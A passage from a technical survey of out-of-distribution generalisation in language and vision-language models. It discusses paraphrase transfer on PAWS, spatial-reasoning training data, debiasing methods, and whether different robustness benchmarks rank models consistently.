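With no PAWS pairs in its training data, DIIN ranks both PAWS sets little better than chance. Adding the Quora pairs raises its AUC on the Wikipedia pairs from 46.0% to 70.5%, while training on Wikipedia pairs themselves raises it to 92.9%. The share of the possible gain that carries over is

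(70.5 − 46.0) / (92.9 − 46.0) ≈ 0.52

In the other direction, from Wikipedia to Quora, it is

(58.5 − 32.4) / (77.8 − 32.4) ≈ 0.57

PAWS-Wiki has about four times as many training pairs as PAWS-QQP. The first calculation therefore probably understates how well gains transfer, because it compares training on the smaller PAWS-QQP with training on PAWS-Wiki itself, and the second probably overstates it for the opposite reason. Even with more training pairs, PAWS-Wiki improved results on PAWS-QQP less than PAWS-QQP's own training set did.

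The mix of pairs also matters, since PAWS-QQP contains only word-swapped pairs and PAWS-Wiki contains relatively few. When Zhang and colleagues added 30,397 more swapped pairs from Wikipedia, AUC rose by only 0.6 points on PAWS-Wiki but by 12.1 on PAWS-QQP, and the share of the gain that carried over rose to 84%. These pairs contain no Quora text, so the earlier shortfall was probably due in part to the mix of methods used to generate pairs, although more data of any kind might have helped.

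The QQP column barely changes across the six models, so a developer with only the ordinary QQP test could not tell them apart. Their AUC on PAWS-QQP, however, ranges from 32.4% to 89.9%.

### Tweets and bad translations

The non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP and PAWS-Wiki are mostly sentences with swapped words, while those in QQP are mostly questions on similar topics. In *GAPX*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) studied how paraphrase models transfer when the kind of non-paraphrase changes. They argue that non-paraphrases are the main reason these models transfer badly, because two sentences can differ in meaning in countless ways and each dataset covers only a few of them.

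Their experiments add two more datasets. PIT contains pairs of tweets, labelled by how similar people judged them to be. WMT pairs a correct translation with a machine translation of the same sentence, and the pair counts as a non-paraphrase if people rated the machine translation poorly.

An ordinary classifier learns from paraphrases and non-paraphrases together, so nobody can later remove what it learned from the non-paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues instead trained two copies of BART, a pre-trained model that takes one text as input and generates another. They trained one copy only on paraphrases, to predict the second sentence word by word from the first. The other copy did the same with non-paraphrases. By Bayes' rule, and leaving out a constant for how common paraphrases are, the evidence that sentences s₁ and s₂ are paraphrases is

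S(s₁, s₂) = log P(s₂ | s₁, paraphrase) − log P(s₂ | s₁, non-paraphrase)

The pair counts as a paraphrase if S is at least zero. For test data from another source, Zhou and colleagues replace the second term with a constant, so the label depends only on whether the paraphrase generator gives the second sentence a high enough probability.

The table compares these two versions with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and with GAPX, which chooses between methods for each pair. PAWS here means PAWS-Wiki, and QQP is cut to 10,000 training pairs. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

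| Trained on → tested on | RoBERTa | Both generators | Paraphrase generator only | GAPX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP → QQP | 84.5 | 79.1 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| PAWS → PAWS | 93.6 | 88.5 | 77.1 | 92.7 |
| PIT → PIT | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 79.3 |
| QQP → WMT | 66.9 | 62.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 |
| PIT → WMT | 59.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| PAWS → WMT | 62.8 | 52.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| PAWS → QQP | 63.6 | 54.3 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
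| PAWS → PIT | 63.9 | 53.8 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| PIT → PAWS | 45.5 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 55.5 |
| QQP → PAWS | 46.5 | 49.2 | 69.3 | 54.3 |

The two middle columns are the most direct test of the claim about non-paraphrases, because they use the same paraphrase generator. Removing the non-paraphrase generator lowers scores by 6 to 13 points when the training and test data match, but raises average accuracy on the seven shifts from 55.6% to 71.3%.

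Zhou and colleagues chose the constant by hand to suit the test data (1 for PAWS, 3 for QQP and WMT, and 5 for tweets), an advantage the other models didn't have. But the constant can't explain the whole improvement. They also measured how often a random paraphrase scores higher than a random non-paraphrase, which doesn't depend on any threshold and would be 50% by chance. Removing the non-paraphrase generator raised this figure from 61.3% to 78.7% on average across the shifts. For training on PAWS and testing on WMT, it rose from 50.3% to 84.9%, so learning what swapped sentences look like evidently doesn't help a model recognise a bad translation.

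The advantage is smaller when PAWS is the test, at 7.4 points on this measure after training on QQP and 3.3 after training on PIT. The results support the claim about non-paraphrases for this pair of generators, but less strongly on PAWS. They don't prove that ordinary classifiers fail for the same reason.

WMT can also be used to compare PAWS and QQP as training data, because it favors neither. RoBERTa's accuracy on WMT is 62.8% after training on PAWS and 66.9% after training on QQP, although the PAWS training set is about five times larger. BERT and an ordinary BART classifier are also less accurate after training on PAWS. On the threshold-free measure, RoBERTa and one of the other two models do two to three points better after PAWS, and the third does four points worse. Training on data that breaks the word-overlap shortcut gave no consistent advantage in judging translations.

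PAWS also cannot replace ordinary training data. RoBERTa trained only on PAWS scores 63.6% on QQP, 21 points below RoBERTa trained on QQP. Learning to detect swapped names does little to help a model distinguish two questions that share a topic but ask for different things. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments kept their QQP scores because they were trained on both datasets.

### PAWS pairs look ordinary

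Developers often don't know whether a new example comes from the same distribution as their training data. GAPX estimates this with a third generator, trained on all the pairs from the source, which measures a new pair's perplexity. If the two sentences together contain n words, then

perplexity = (∏ 1 / P(wᵢ | earlier words))^(1/n)

High perplexity means that the words were hard to predict. If a pair's perplexity is higher than that of about 90% of held-out pairs from the training source, GAPX relies almost entirely on the paraphrase generator. Otherwise, it uses RoBERTa's answer.

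GAPX works well on most of the shifts, raising average accuracy from RoBERTa's 58.4% to 68.2%. It largely fails on the shift from QQP to PAWS, where it scores 54.3%, about the same as always answering "not a paraphrase". The paraphrase generator alone scores 69.3% on that shift. GAPX probably treats many PAWS pairs as familiar and uses RoBERTa's answer, because the second sentence in each pair repeats the words of the first and is therefore easy to predict.

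This problem should affect other detectors that examine only the inputs. A test that breaks a correlation changes how the inputs relate to the labels, but each input may still look normal.

Zhou and colleagues also applied product of experts, one of the debiasing methods described earlier, to BERT. Average accuracy on the seven shifts fell from 56.8% to 55.0%. Their bias model received only the first sentence of each pair, so it couldn't use word overlap between the two sentences, and the method was unlikely to remove that shortcut.

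### A small drop from a low starting point

Yang and colleagues trained blind baselines to choose a predicate for two objects. The ones trained on SpatialSense seem to transfer very well. Unlike those trained on VRD or Visual Genome, they lost no accuracy on the other datasets, and they gained an average of 1.8 points when they used object names and 5.2 when they used positions.

A small drop can mean that a model's score was already low, and the language-only baseline started from just 39.8%. Random guessing would produce no drop, so comparing models' scores on the same test is more informative than comparing their drops.

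The language-only baseline trained on SpatialSense did worse on both VRD and Visual Genome than baselines trained on either of those datasets. On VRD, it scored 40.3%, compared with 66.9% for the one trained on VRD and 50.8% for the one trained on Visual Genome. On Visual Genome, it scored 42.8%, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on Visual Genome and 45.2% for the one trained on VRD. Always answering "on" would probably have scored higher on Visual Genome, where most spatial relations use that word.

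Position cues transferred better. The 2D-only baseline scored 44.6% on VRD when trained on SpatialSense, compared with 38.2% when trained on Visual Genome. On Visual Genome, it scored 52.5% when trained on SpatialSense, almost the same as when trained on VRD. Position cues learned from SpatialSense therefore seem about as useful on other datasets as those learned from an ordinary dataset, even though SpatialSense's annotators often chose relations with misleading positions.

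These results don't show better spatial skill, because the baselines never receive the photograph. They learned weaker shortcuts because names, positions and predicates are less strongly associated in SpatialSense, so their scores depend less on which dataset the test comes from. To show that SpatialSense teaches spatial skill, researchers would need to train one copy of an image model on it and another on ordinary relations, then compare the two on a third dataset.

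### Three million questions about rooms and tables

More recent projects train vision-language models directly on large collections of spatial questions. In *ROBOSPATIAL* (2024), Song, Blukis and colleagues describe one such collection, built for robots, with about three million questions. Their program uses 3D scans of rooms and tabletops to work out where each object is relative to the others, from the camera's viewpoint, from the object's own and in a fixed frame for the whole scene. It then fills in question templates. Some questions ask whether a relation holds or whether an object would fit in a space, and others ask the model to point to a free spot.

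Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, trained a model called SpatialLadder on far less data, 26,610 examples, but in three stages. The model first learned to locate objects, then to answer questions about size, distance and direction, and finally to reason step by step through reinforcement learning.

Both papers tested their models on held-out questions of the kind used in training and on benchmarks from other groups. In the table, the outside score for the RoboSpatial models comes from the spatial part of BLINK, a set of visual reasoning questions, and the outside score for SpatialLadder is an average over three benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

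| Starting model | Training data | Inside the training domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA | RoboSpatial | 40.2 → 63.9 | 72.7 → 79.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | RoboSpatial | 30.3 → 60.5 | 71.3 → 79.0 |
| SpaceLLaVA | RoboSpatial | 43.6 → 65.7 | 76.2 → 81.8 |
| RoboPoint | RoboSpatial | 38.9 → 70.6 | 63.6 → 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SpatialLadder | 38.8 → 62.3 | 43.6 → 50.8 |

Gains outside the training domain are between 5.6 and 7.7 points, compared with 22 to 32 points inside it. Comparing points slightly exaggerates the difference for RoboSpatial, because its models had less room to improve on BLINK. VILA's errors fell by 26% on BLINK and 40% inside the training domain, while RoboPoint's fell by 19% and 52%.

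Some of the inside gain is probably not spatial skill. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT correctly answered only 32.7% of the yes/no questions about whether an object would fit in an indoor space, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may often have answered in the wrong format or favoured one answer, and training on the same kind of question corrects both.

SpatialLadder's inside score has a different weakness because it includes VSI-Bench, and Li and colleagues adapted their training questions from VSI-Bench's templates. In Brown and colleagues' earlier experiment, similar training raised a model's VSI-Bench score almost as much without the video as with it. This suggests that part of SpatialLadder's 16.3-point gain on VSI-Bench may come from patterns in the answers. Training a text-only model on the same questions would show how much.

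The outside tests are small. The BLINK scores are all consistent with a test of 143 questions, so a seven-point gain would be ten more right answers. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gains, since all four models improved. The same models gained 15 to 21 points on the position questions in another benchmark, SpatialBench, but those scores are consistent with only 34 questions, so 21 points would be seven more right answers.

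Song and colleagues also measured transfer within their own dataset by training models on rooms and testing them on tabletops, and the reverse. RoboPoint and LEO, a model that takes 3D input, gained between 5 and 13 points. When trained on both kinds of scene, they gained 27 to 32. The comparison is approximate because the untrained scores in this experiment don't match those in the paper's main results, but it suggests that a change of scene type alone removes more than half of the gain, even with the same question templates.

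In the final test, a robot arm had to pick up and place objects according to the model's answers. Training on RoboSpatial raised LLaVA-NeXT's success rate from 23.7% to 52.6%, but RoboPoint's only from 44.7% to 46.2%. RoboPoint had gained slightly more than LLaVA-NeXT on the held-out questions. The six models received just over 200 queries in total, so RoboPoint's improvement on the robot test amounts to less than one task.

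### The larger model already knew left from right

Ogezi and Shi (2025), in *SpaRE*, generated training data from detailed descriptions of real photographs. A language model turned the descriptions into 3.4 million questions and answers about spatial relations, and a check of 400 samples found errors in about 4%. Ogezi and Shi then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2-VL. They report no score on held-out questions of the same kind, so nobody can work out what share of the gain carried over. The outside results, in per cent, are:

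| Test | Two billion parameters | Seven billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| VSR | 70.3 → 80.8 | 82.3 → 85.4 |
| What's Up, tables and chairs | 44.6 → 93.4 | 99.5 → 100 |
| What's Up, tabletop | 79.1 → 95.1 | 99.3 → 100 |
| 3DSRBench | 46.5 → 54.4 | 49.2 → 57.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 58.6 → 63.5 | 67.7 → 68.8 |

The smaller model's gain of almost 49 points on tables and chairs is the largest here. The trained model scores 93.4%, well above the 75% that a model could reach by mastering only "on" and "under", so it must also have learned to tell left from right in most of these photographs.

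The larger model scored 99.5% on the same photographs without this training, so the gain depends heavily on what the starting model lacks. This one test contributes more than half of the smaller model's total improvement. The paper's text gives the average improvement as about 9 points, but its table gives 17.8.

VSR overlaps partly with SpaRE's training domain because its photographs come from COCO, which also supplied some of SpaRE's training images. RealWorldQA, which uses everyday scenes, is further from the training data and shows the smallest gain for the two-billion-parameter model. Both models remain below 60% on 3DSRBench, and Ogezi and Shi attribute this to questions that require another person's viewpoint. The descriptions used to create their training data are mostly from the viewer's perspective, so more data of the same kind might not help.

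The outside benchmarks in all three projects mainly change the images and the wording of the questions, and none was built to break a correlation in the new training data. The gains are therefore evidence that spatial training transfers to new domains, but they don't show whether the trained models would resist a shortcut that the training introduced.

### When the shortcut changes

Some debiasing methods aim to work without anyone naming the shortcut. JTT trains a model briefly, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. EIIL uses a first model to divide the training data into groups in which the suspected shortcut works to different degrees, then favours rules that hold in every group. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) compare both with their own method, Q-Diversity, in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*. Q-Diversity learns the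 groups and the classifier together, and blends examples to add variety to the rarer group.

They first used MultiNLI (MNLI above), where negation words such as "not" often accompany the label "contradiction". The first column of results below gives accuracy on the combination of label and negation that the model handled worst. They then tested models trained on MultiNLI on seven other inference datasets. For sentiment, they trained models on film-review sentences from SST-2 and tested them on tweets, Yelp reviews and other datasets. All figures are percentages.

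| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | Seven other inference sets, average | SST-2's own test | Six other sentiment sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.4 | 64.8 | 91.9 | 82.3 |
| EIIL | 64.7 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| JTT | 64.4 | 64.7 | 80.8 | 69.3 |
| Q-Diversity | 77.7 | 69.2 | 90.6 | 83.5 |

On natural language inference, all three methods helped with the negation shortcut, but their gains elsewhere were much smaller. Q-Diversity gained 17.3 points on the worst group and an average of 4.5 on the other sets. JTT's average on those sets barely changed because it gained 3.2 points on HANS, which targets word overlap, but lost 3.7 on WaNLI, which people and a language model wrote together. No method helped much on the third round of ANLI, the adversarial set described earlier. Every score there was between 28% and 33%, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing among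 three labels.

The sentiment results are much worse for EIIL and JTT, which fell 17 and 13 points below ordinary training on the other sets. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two methods overfit the training source, but that doesn't explain EIIL's 25-point loss on SST-2's own test, which looks more like a failure to learn the task. SST-2 has no well-known dominant shortcut for these methods to remove. The examples that a first model gets wrong may be hard or mislabelled, in which case giving them more weight would do harm. These comparisons come from the developers of the winning method, so independent ones would be useful.

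Adding counterfactual examples to the training data can also target a shortcut. People make these by slightly editing existing examples so that the correct label changes, much as they do for contrast sets, which are used for testing. Joshi and He (2022), cited by Wu and colleagues, found that such data helps less on new distributions when the edits lack variety. A model can learn the kinds of change that the editors made and still miss others.

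Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) reported this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using pictures of city and country cars in which the background and a nearby object both usually match the type of car. A model discouraged from using one of these cues can still get most of its training examples right by relying more on the other.

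### Learning to distrust the obvious answer

Training against many shortcuts at once might work better if fixing one leaves the rest. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025). They started with the 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o got wrong, out of 55,911, and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue. In one example, a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day and the model answers that it is raining.

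GPT-4o proposed the misleading cues, and people checked them. The researchers generated ten images with each cue and ten without it. They kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 types of shortcut, each with one original question and ten synthetic images.

Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the synthetic images for most of the types and tested them on the original questions for the 20% left out of training, about 25 types. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

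| Fine-tuning data | Original questions, unseen shortcuts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original questions with shortcuts | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic images with shortcuts | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The rise from 35.2% to 78.4% is too large to be noise, even with only about 25 test questions per run. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions didn't help, so more training on the format can't explain the rise. The other model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, improved from 41.6% to 80.0%. This is the strongest evidence here of transfer between different shortcuts.

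But every shortcut, whether seen in training or not, involves a conspicuous cue that suggests a wrong answer, because the researchers selected the questions that way. About 70% of the shortcut types involve either the most prominent thing in the picture or objects that usually appear together. A model could therefore do well by learning to reject the answer that the most obvious cue suggests, much as models could exploit VQA-CP by reversing the usual answers.

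The results on ordinary questions are consistent with this, since Qwen's accuracy fell by 14 points and Llama's by almost 17. A model that had simply learned to examine images more carefully shouldn't get worse at ordinary questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues explain the drop differently, saying the models had relied on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. Both explanations could be partly right, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

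Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading cues are. If they occur in a share q of the questions, the synthetic training changes Qwen's overall accuracy by

43.2q − 14.0(1 − q)

percentage points. This is positive only if q is above about 24%. The 124 verified cases make up 0.2% of the questions that the researchers started with. Their filters were strict and covered only GPT-4o's errors, so the true share for Qwen is probably higher, but it's unlikely to be anywhere near a quarter. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduces the required share only to about 19%.

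A warning in the prompt can also raise accuracy without fine-tuning. Yang, Lee and colleagues told the models that an image might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these before answering. In a separate test on all 124 original questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 37.9% to 51.6%. The gain is much smaller than the one from fine-tuning, but Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions also rose slightly, from 70.2% to 72.2%.

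## Do different out-of-distribution tests agree on which model is most robust?

Out-of-distribution tests don't always rank models in the same order, so a developer choosing a model for new kinds of data may need more than one test. Tests that only move to a new domain often rank models in the same order as in-distribution accuracy does, and in those cases the developer could choose without them. Tests that break a shortcut match that order less reliably, and they can also rank models differently from one another.

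### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, for *Accuracy on the Line* and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data with its accuracy on data from another source. On many datasets, plotting one accuracy against the other put the models almost exactly on one straight line, even though they ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks.

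The line appears after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On that scale, a line fitted to 1,060 models explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy between CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of it. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Models generally lost a predictable amount of accuracy on the new data. Longer training or more training data from the same source moved a model along the line.

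Some shifts did not follow this pattern. In Camelyon17, models detect whether a tissue image contains a tumour, and the out-of-distribution images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital's images. When Miller and colleagues added a simple kind of random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation.

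Models that never trained on the task's own data can also deviate from the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Classifiers trained on ImageNet and applied directly to CIFAR-10 followed a different trend, losing less accuracy on the reproduced test set. This matters for large language models used without fine-tuning, because they have no obvious in-distribution test for a given task.

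### Why a challenge set can leave the line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model. Two classes of points lie around the centres μ and −μ in a space with d dimensions, with spread σ in every direction. The new distribution changes the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and the spread to γσ. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve, a linear classifier with weights θ satisfies

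Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is the line. For example, if α/γ = 0.7, models that score 90% and 95% in-distribution would score about 82% and 88% on the new data.

The second term measures how far a model departs from the line, and it depends on the angle between the model's weights and the direction of the shift. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given model's weights. With 100,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.003, so every model stays close to the line. If someone chooses Δ knowing the models, the cosine can be large and differ from model to model.

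A challenge set resembles the second case. Zhang and colleagues chose sentence pairs for PAWS in which word overlap is misleading, and models trained on QQP rely on overlap to different degrees. A change from news articles to tweets wasn't designed around any model's weakness, although it may still expose one.

### When the line slopes downward

Higher in-distribution accuracy can even go with lower accuracy elsewhere. Suppose that a cue gives the right answer for 95% of ordinary examples but only 5% of a challenge set, and that a model's imperfect version of the intended rule is right 85% of the time on both. If the model follows the cue on a random share r of examples and the intended rule on the rest, its accuracies are

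in-distribution: 0.85 + 0.10r

challenge set: 0.85 − 0.80r

Raising r from 0.2 to 0.6 raises in-distribution accuracy from 87% to 91% and lowers accuracy on the challenge set from 69% to 37%. But if the models differ only in how well they have learned the intended rule, both accuracies rise together. Whether the line slopes up or down therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on the test.

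*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for linear regression and argues that earlier studies missed downward lines because of the models they compared. The researchers took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and repeatedly retrained the last layer of each, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on the new hospital. When the researchers plotted only the versions trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the downward lines disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different results on the new hospital.

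The trend was clearest among classifiers trained with an extra term that pushed them to use different features, which is not how developers usually train models. But Teney and colleagues also found downward trends with standard training methods on four of five further datasets. One was waterbirds, where the background is a known shortcut. They say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

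Besides shortcuts, noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to reverse the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

### A rising average and a falling majority

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on an out-of-distribution test as a whole but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They chose the examples using one set of models, then checked the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on those examples using other models.

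The largest such group, as a share of its test set, was a selected 55,000 of 71,433 chest X-rays (77%) from a hospital system outside the training data. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.60 on this group, compared with 0.86 on all the X-rays. In PACS, the dataset of photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, the largest group with a correlation of −0.3 or lower was only 6% of the test images.

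A search for bad examples tends to find some, but random groups of the same size kept their strong positive correlations. The examples misclassified most often had correlations near zero, so general difficulty can't explain the result either.

However, the correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy falls. If a model with better in-distribution accuracy also does better on the whole X-ray test, the drop in its accuracy on the selected 77% must be less than 23/77, or about 30%, of the rise on the other 23%. The decline could therefore be fairly small even though it affects many X-rays.

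Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a good test of whether models rely on shortcuts shouldn't show a strong upward line. By this standard, most of the leading benchmarks they examined are unsuitable. The argument is persuasive for models that differ mainly in how much they use a shortcut, but a challenge set can show an upward line when models differ in other ways. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, five models ranked in the same order on HANS as on MNLI, probably because more pre-training and larger size improved accuracy on both.

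### Counting pairs of models

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. For each pair of models, the two tests either prefer the same model or prefer different ones. With C pairs of the first kind, D of the second and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Tu and colleagues' five models provide a small example:

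| Model | Rank on QQP | Rank on PAWS-QQP | Rank on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pre-training | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| BERT-base | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| BERT-large | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Five models make ten pairs. QQP and PAWS-QQP order six pairs the same way and four the opposite way, so tau is 0.2. PAWS-QQP and HANS order five the same way and five the opposite way, so tau is 0, although both tests target word overlap.

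This is weak evidence. With only five models, the tau of two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.4. The PAWS-QQP scores are also too close together to rank the models reliably. The models tested on HANS were fine-tuned on MNLI and those tested on PAWS-QQP were fine-tuned on QQP, so the two rankings cover the same pre-trained models but different classifiers.

Ordinary benchmarks don't agree perfectly either. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compares rankings of language models on mathematics tests and finds taus of about 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and the other tests.

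### Ten models, five shortcuts and SQuAD

The SQuAD study by Štefánik and colleagues compared out-of-distribution scores with a direct measure of shortcut use in ten models. Five of them were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the others to cover more model families.

Each of the five shortcuts is a rule for choosing a phrase from the passage. A model might choose a phrase that is close to words from the question, contains some of those words, matches the question's rarer words, or has a typical length. It might also choose the first item of the type requested, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "who".

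To measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't. They then calculated the relative drop in a model's accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that scored 90% and 81%, for example, would have a relative drop of 10%. This method needs no new data, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. Long answers may be harder to reproduce exactly, even for a model that doesn't prefer short ones.

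Averaged over the five shortcuts, the drops ranged from 3.6% for an ELECTRA-large model to 7.2% for BERT-base. Štefánik and colleagues ranked the models on each shortcut, averaged the ranks and compared the resulting order with the ranking from each dataset. The table shows how many of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models each dataset puts in the same order as the shortcut ranking, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows RoBERTa-large's average drop after the researchers trained it on each dataset in a separate experiment.

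| Dataset used for ranking | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order | Tau | Average drop after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 37 | 6 | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 24 | 20 | 0.09 | 3.2 |

The missing pairs are ties, which tau adjusts for slightly. The paper gives two values for TriviaQA, 0.81 in its correlation chart and 0.87 in a summary table. The ten models' scores reproduce 0.81, so 0.87 appears to be a mistake. For AdversarialQA, the scores also reproduce the chart's value, 0.76, so the table's 0.78 appears to be a mistake too.

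TriviaQA puts only two fewer pairs of models in the wrong order than SQuAD's own held-out questions do, which is too little to show that it is a better test. The taus for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are low. Unrelated rankings of ten models produce taus with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so neither dataset shows a clear relation to shortcut use.

Štefánik and colleagues partly attribute the problem to shortcuts that the datasets share. If a shortcut works in both SQuAD and the new dataset, relying on it could even raise a model's out-of-distribution score. The last column supports the claim that the datasets share shortcuts, because models trained on the other datasets also do worse on SQuAD questions that the shortcuts can't solve. But the size of this drop doesn't explain which datasets rank models badly. TriviaQA has the highest tau even though training on it produces nearly the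 largest drop, while NaturalQuestions has the lowest tau with about the same drop as SQuAD.

The researchers' other suggestion seems more promising for those two datasets. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so scores may largely measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar format. On NaturalQuestions, XLM-R-large scored 44%, while the smaller RoBERTa-base models scored about 63%.

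A test with a high tau can still rank the wrong model first. SearchQA correctly ranked ELECTRA-large first, by almost nine points. On TriviaQA, DeBERTa-large beat it by 0.08 points, effectively a tie. NewsQA and NaturalQuestions both ranked T5-large first, though its average drop was 4.7%.

The shortcut ranking is also an imperfect standard, because averaging ranks gives every shortcut the same weight. The drops were at least 10% for answer length but never above 1.6% for words shared with the question.

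### From GLUE to GLUE-X

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the broadest comparison in language, mostly tests new domains. It fine-tuned language models on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark and tested them on 15 other datasets. No model was best at every task, but in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a roughly linear relationship in most cases. The published averages for 19 models give a tau of 0.83 between GLUE and GLUE-X. ELECTRA-large came first on both, but its average fell from 89.2% on GLUE to 74.6% on GLUE-X, where people scored 80.1%.

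This agreement doesn't settle the question for PAWS. GLUE-X tests QQP-trained paraphrase models on pairs of news sentences and pairs of tweets, not on scrambled sentences. A model that relies on word overlap may do worse on tweets, but nobody selected those pairs to make overlap fail. An average over eight tasks can also hide disagreements between individual tests.

### Better at science questions, worse at scrambled sentences

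Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested the same fine-tuned models on both PAWS and HANS. They fine-tuned seven open language models, four from the OPT family and three from the OLMo 2 family, each on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. They removed the "neutral" examples so that every question had a yes-or-no answer, then tested each model on seven other datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI.

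| Model | SNLI (in-distribution) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, which draws on science exam questions, while OLMo 2 leads by 20 on PAWS. A developer who used only one of these tests would choose OPT or OLMo 2 depending on the test.

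Across all seven models, PAWS and HANS have a tau of 0.62 after training on SNLI and 0.33 after training on MNLI. PAWS and SciTail have a tau of −0.33 after training on SNLI and −0.43 after training on MNLI. These values are negative because every OPT model beats every OLMo 2 model on SciTail but loses to it on PAWS. Two model families are too few to tell whether this pattern holds more generally.

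Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether tests agree for reasons other than general ability. They saved each model at several points during fine-tuning and predicted its score on every test from its in-distribution accuracy at that point. The residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

e = actual out-of-distribution score − predicted score

They then correlated the residuals for each pair of tests. A positive correlation means that a model that does better than expected on one test tends to do so on the other. They found no consistent pattern. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and using larger models or a different training set didn't make the results more consistent.

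Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. The OPT models' average accuracy on PAWS stayed between 46% and 51% after training on 128 examples, close to guessing, so there was little real change in skill to correlate across tests. The results are a reason not to rely on a single test, but they don't prove that the tests would agree as little on well-trained models.

### What ten labelled examples can tell

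Another way to compare models is to label a few examples from the new source. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues tried to rank models on PAWS and HANS from ten examples in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022). They created models with similar in-distribution accuracy but different out-of-distribution accuracy, partly by adding small amounts of data similar to the test data to the training set.

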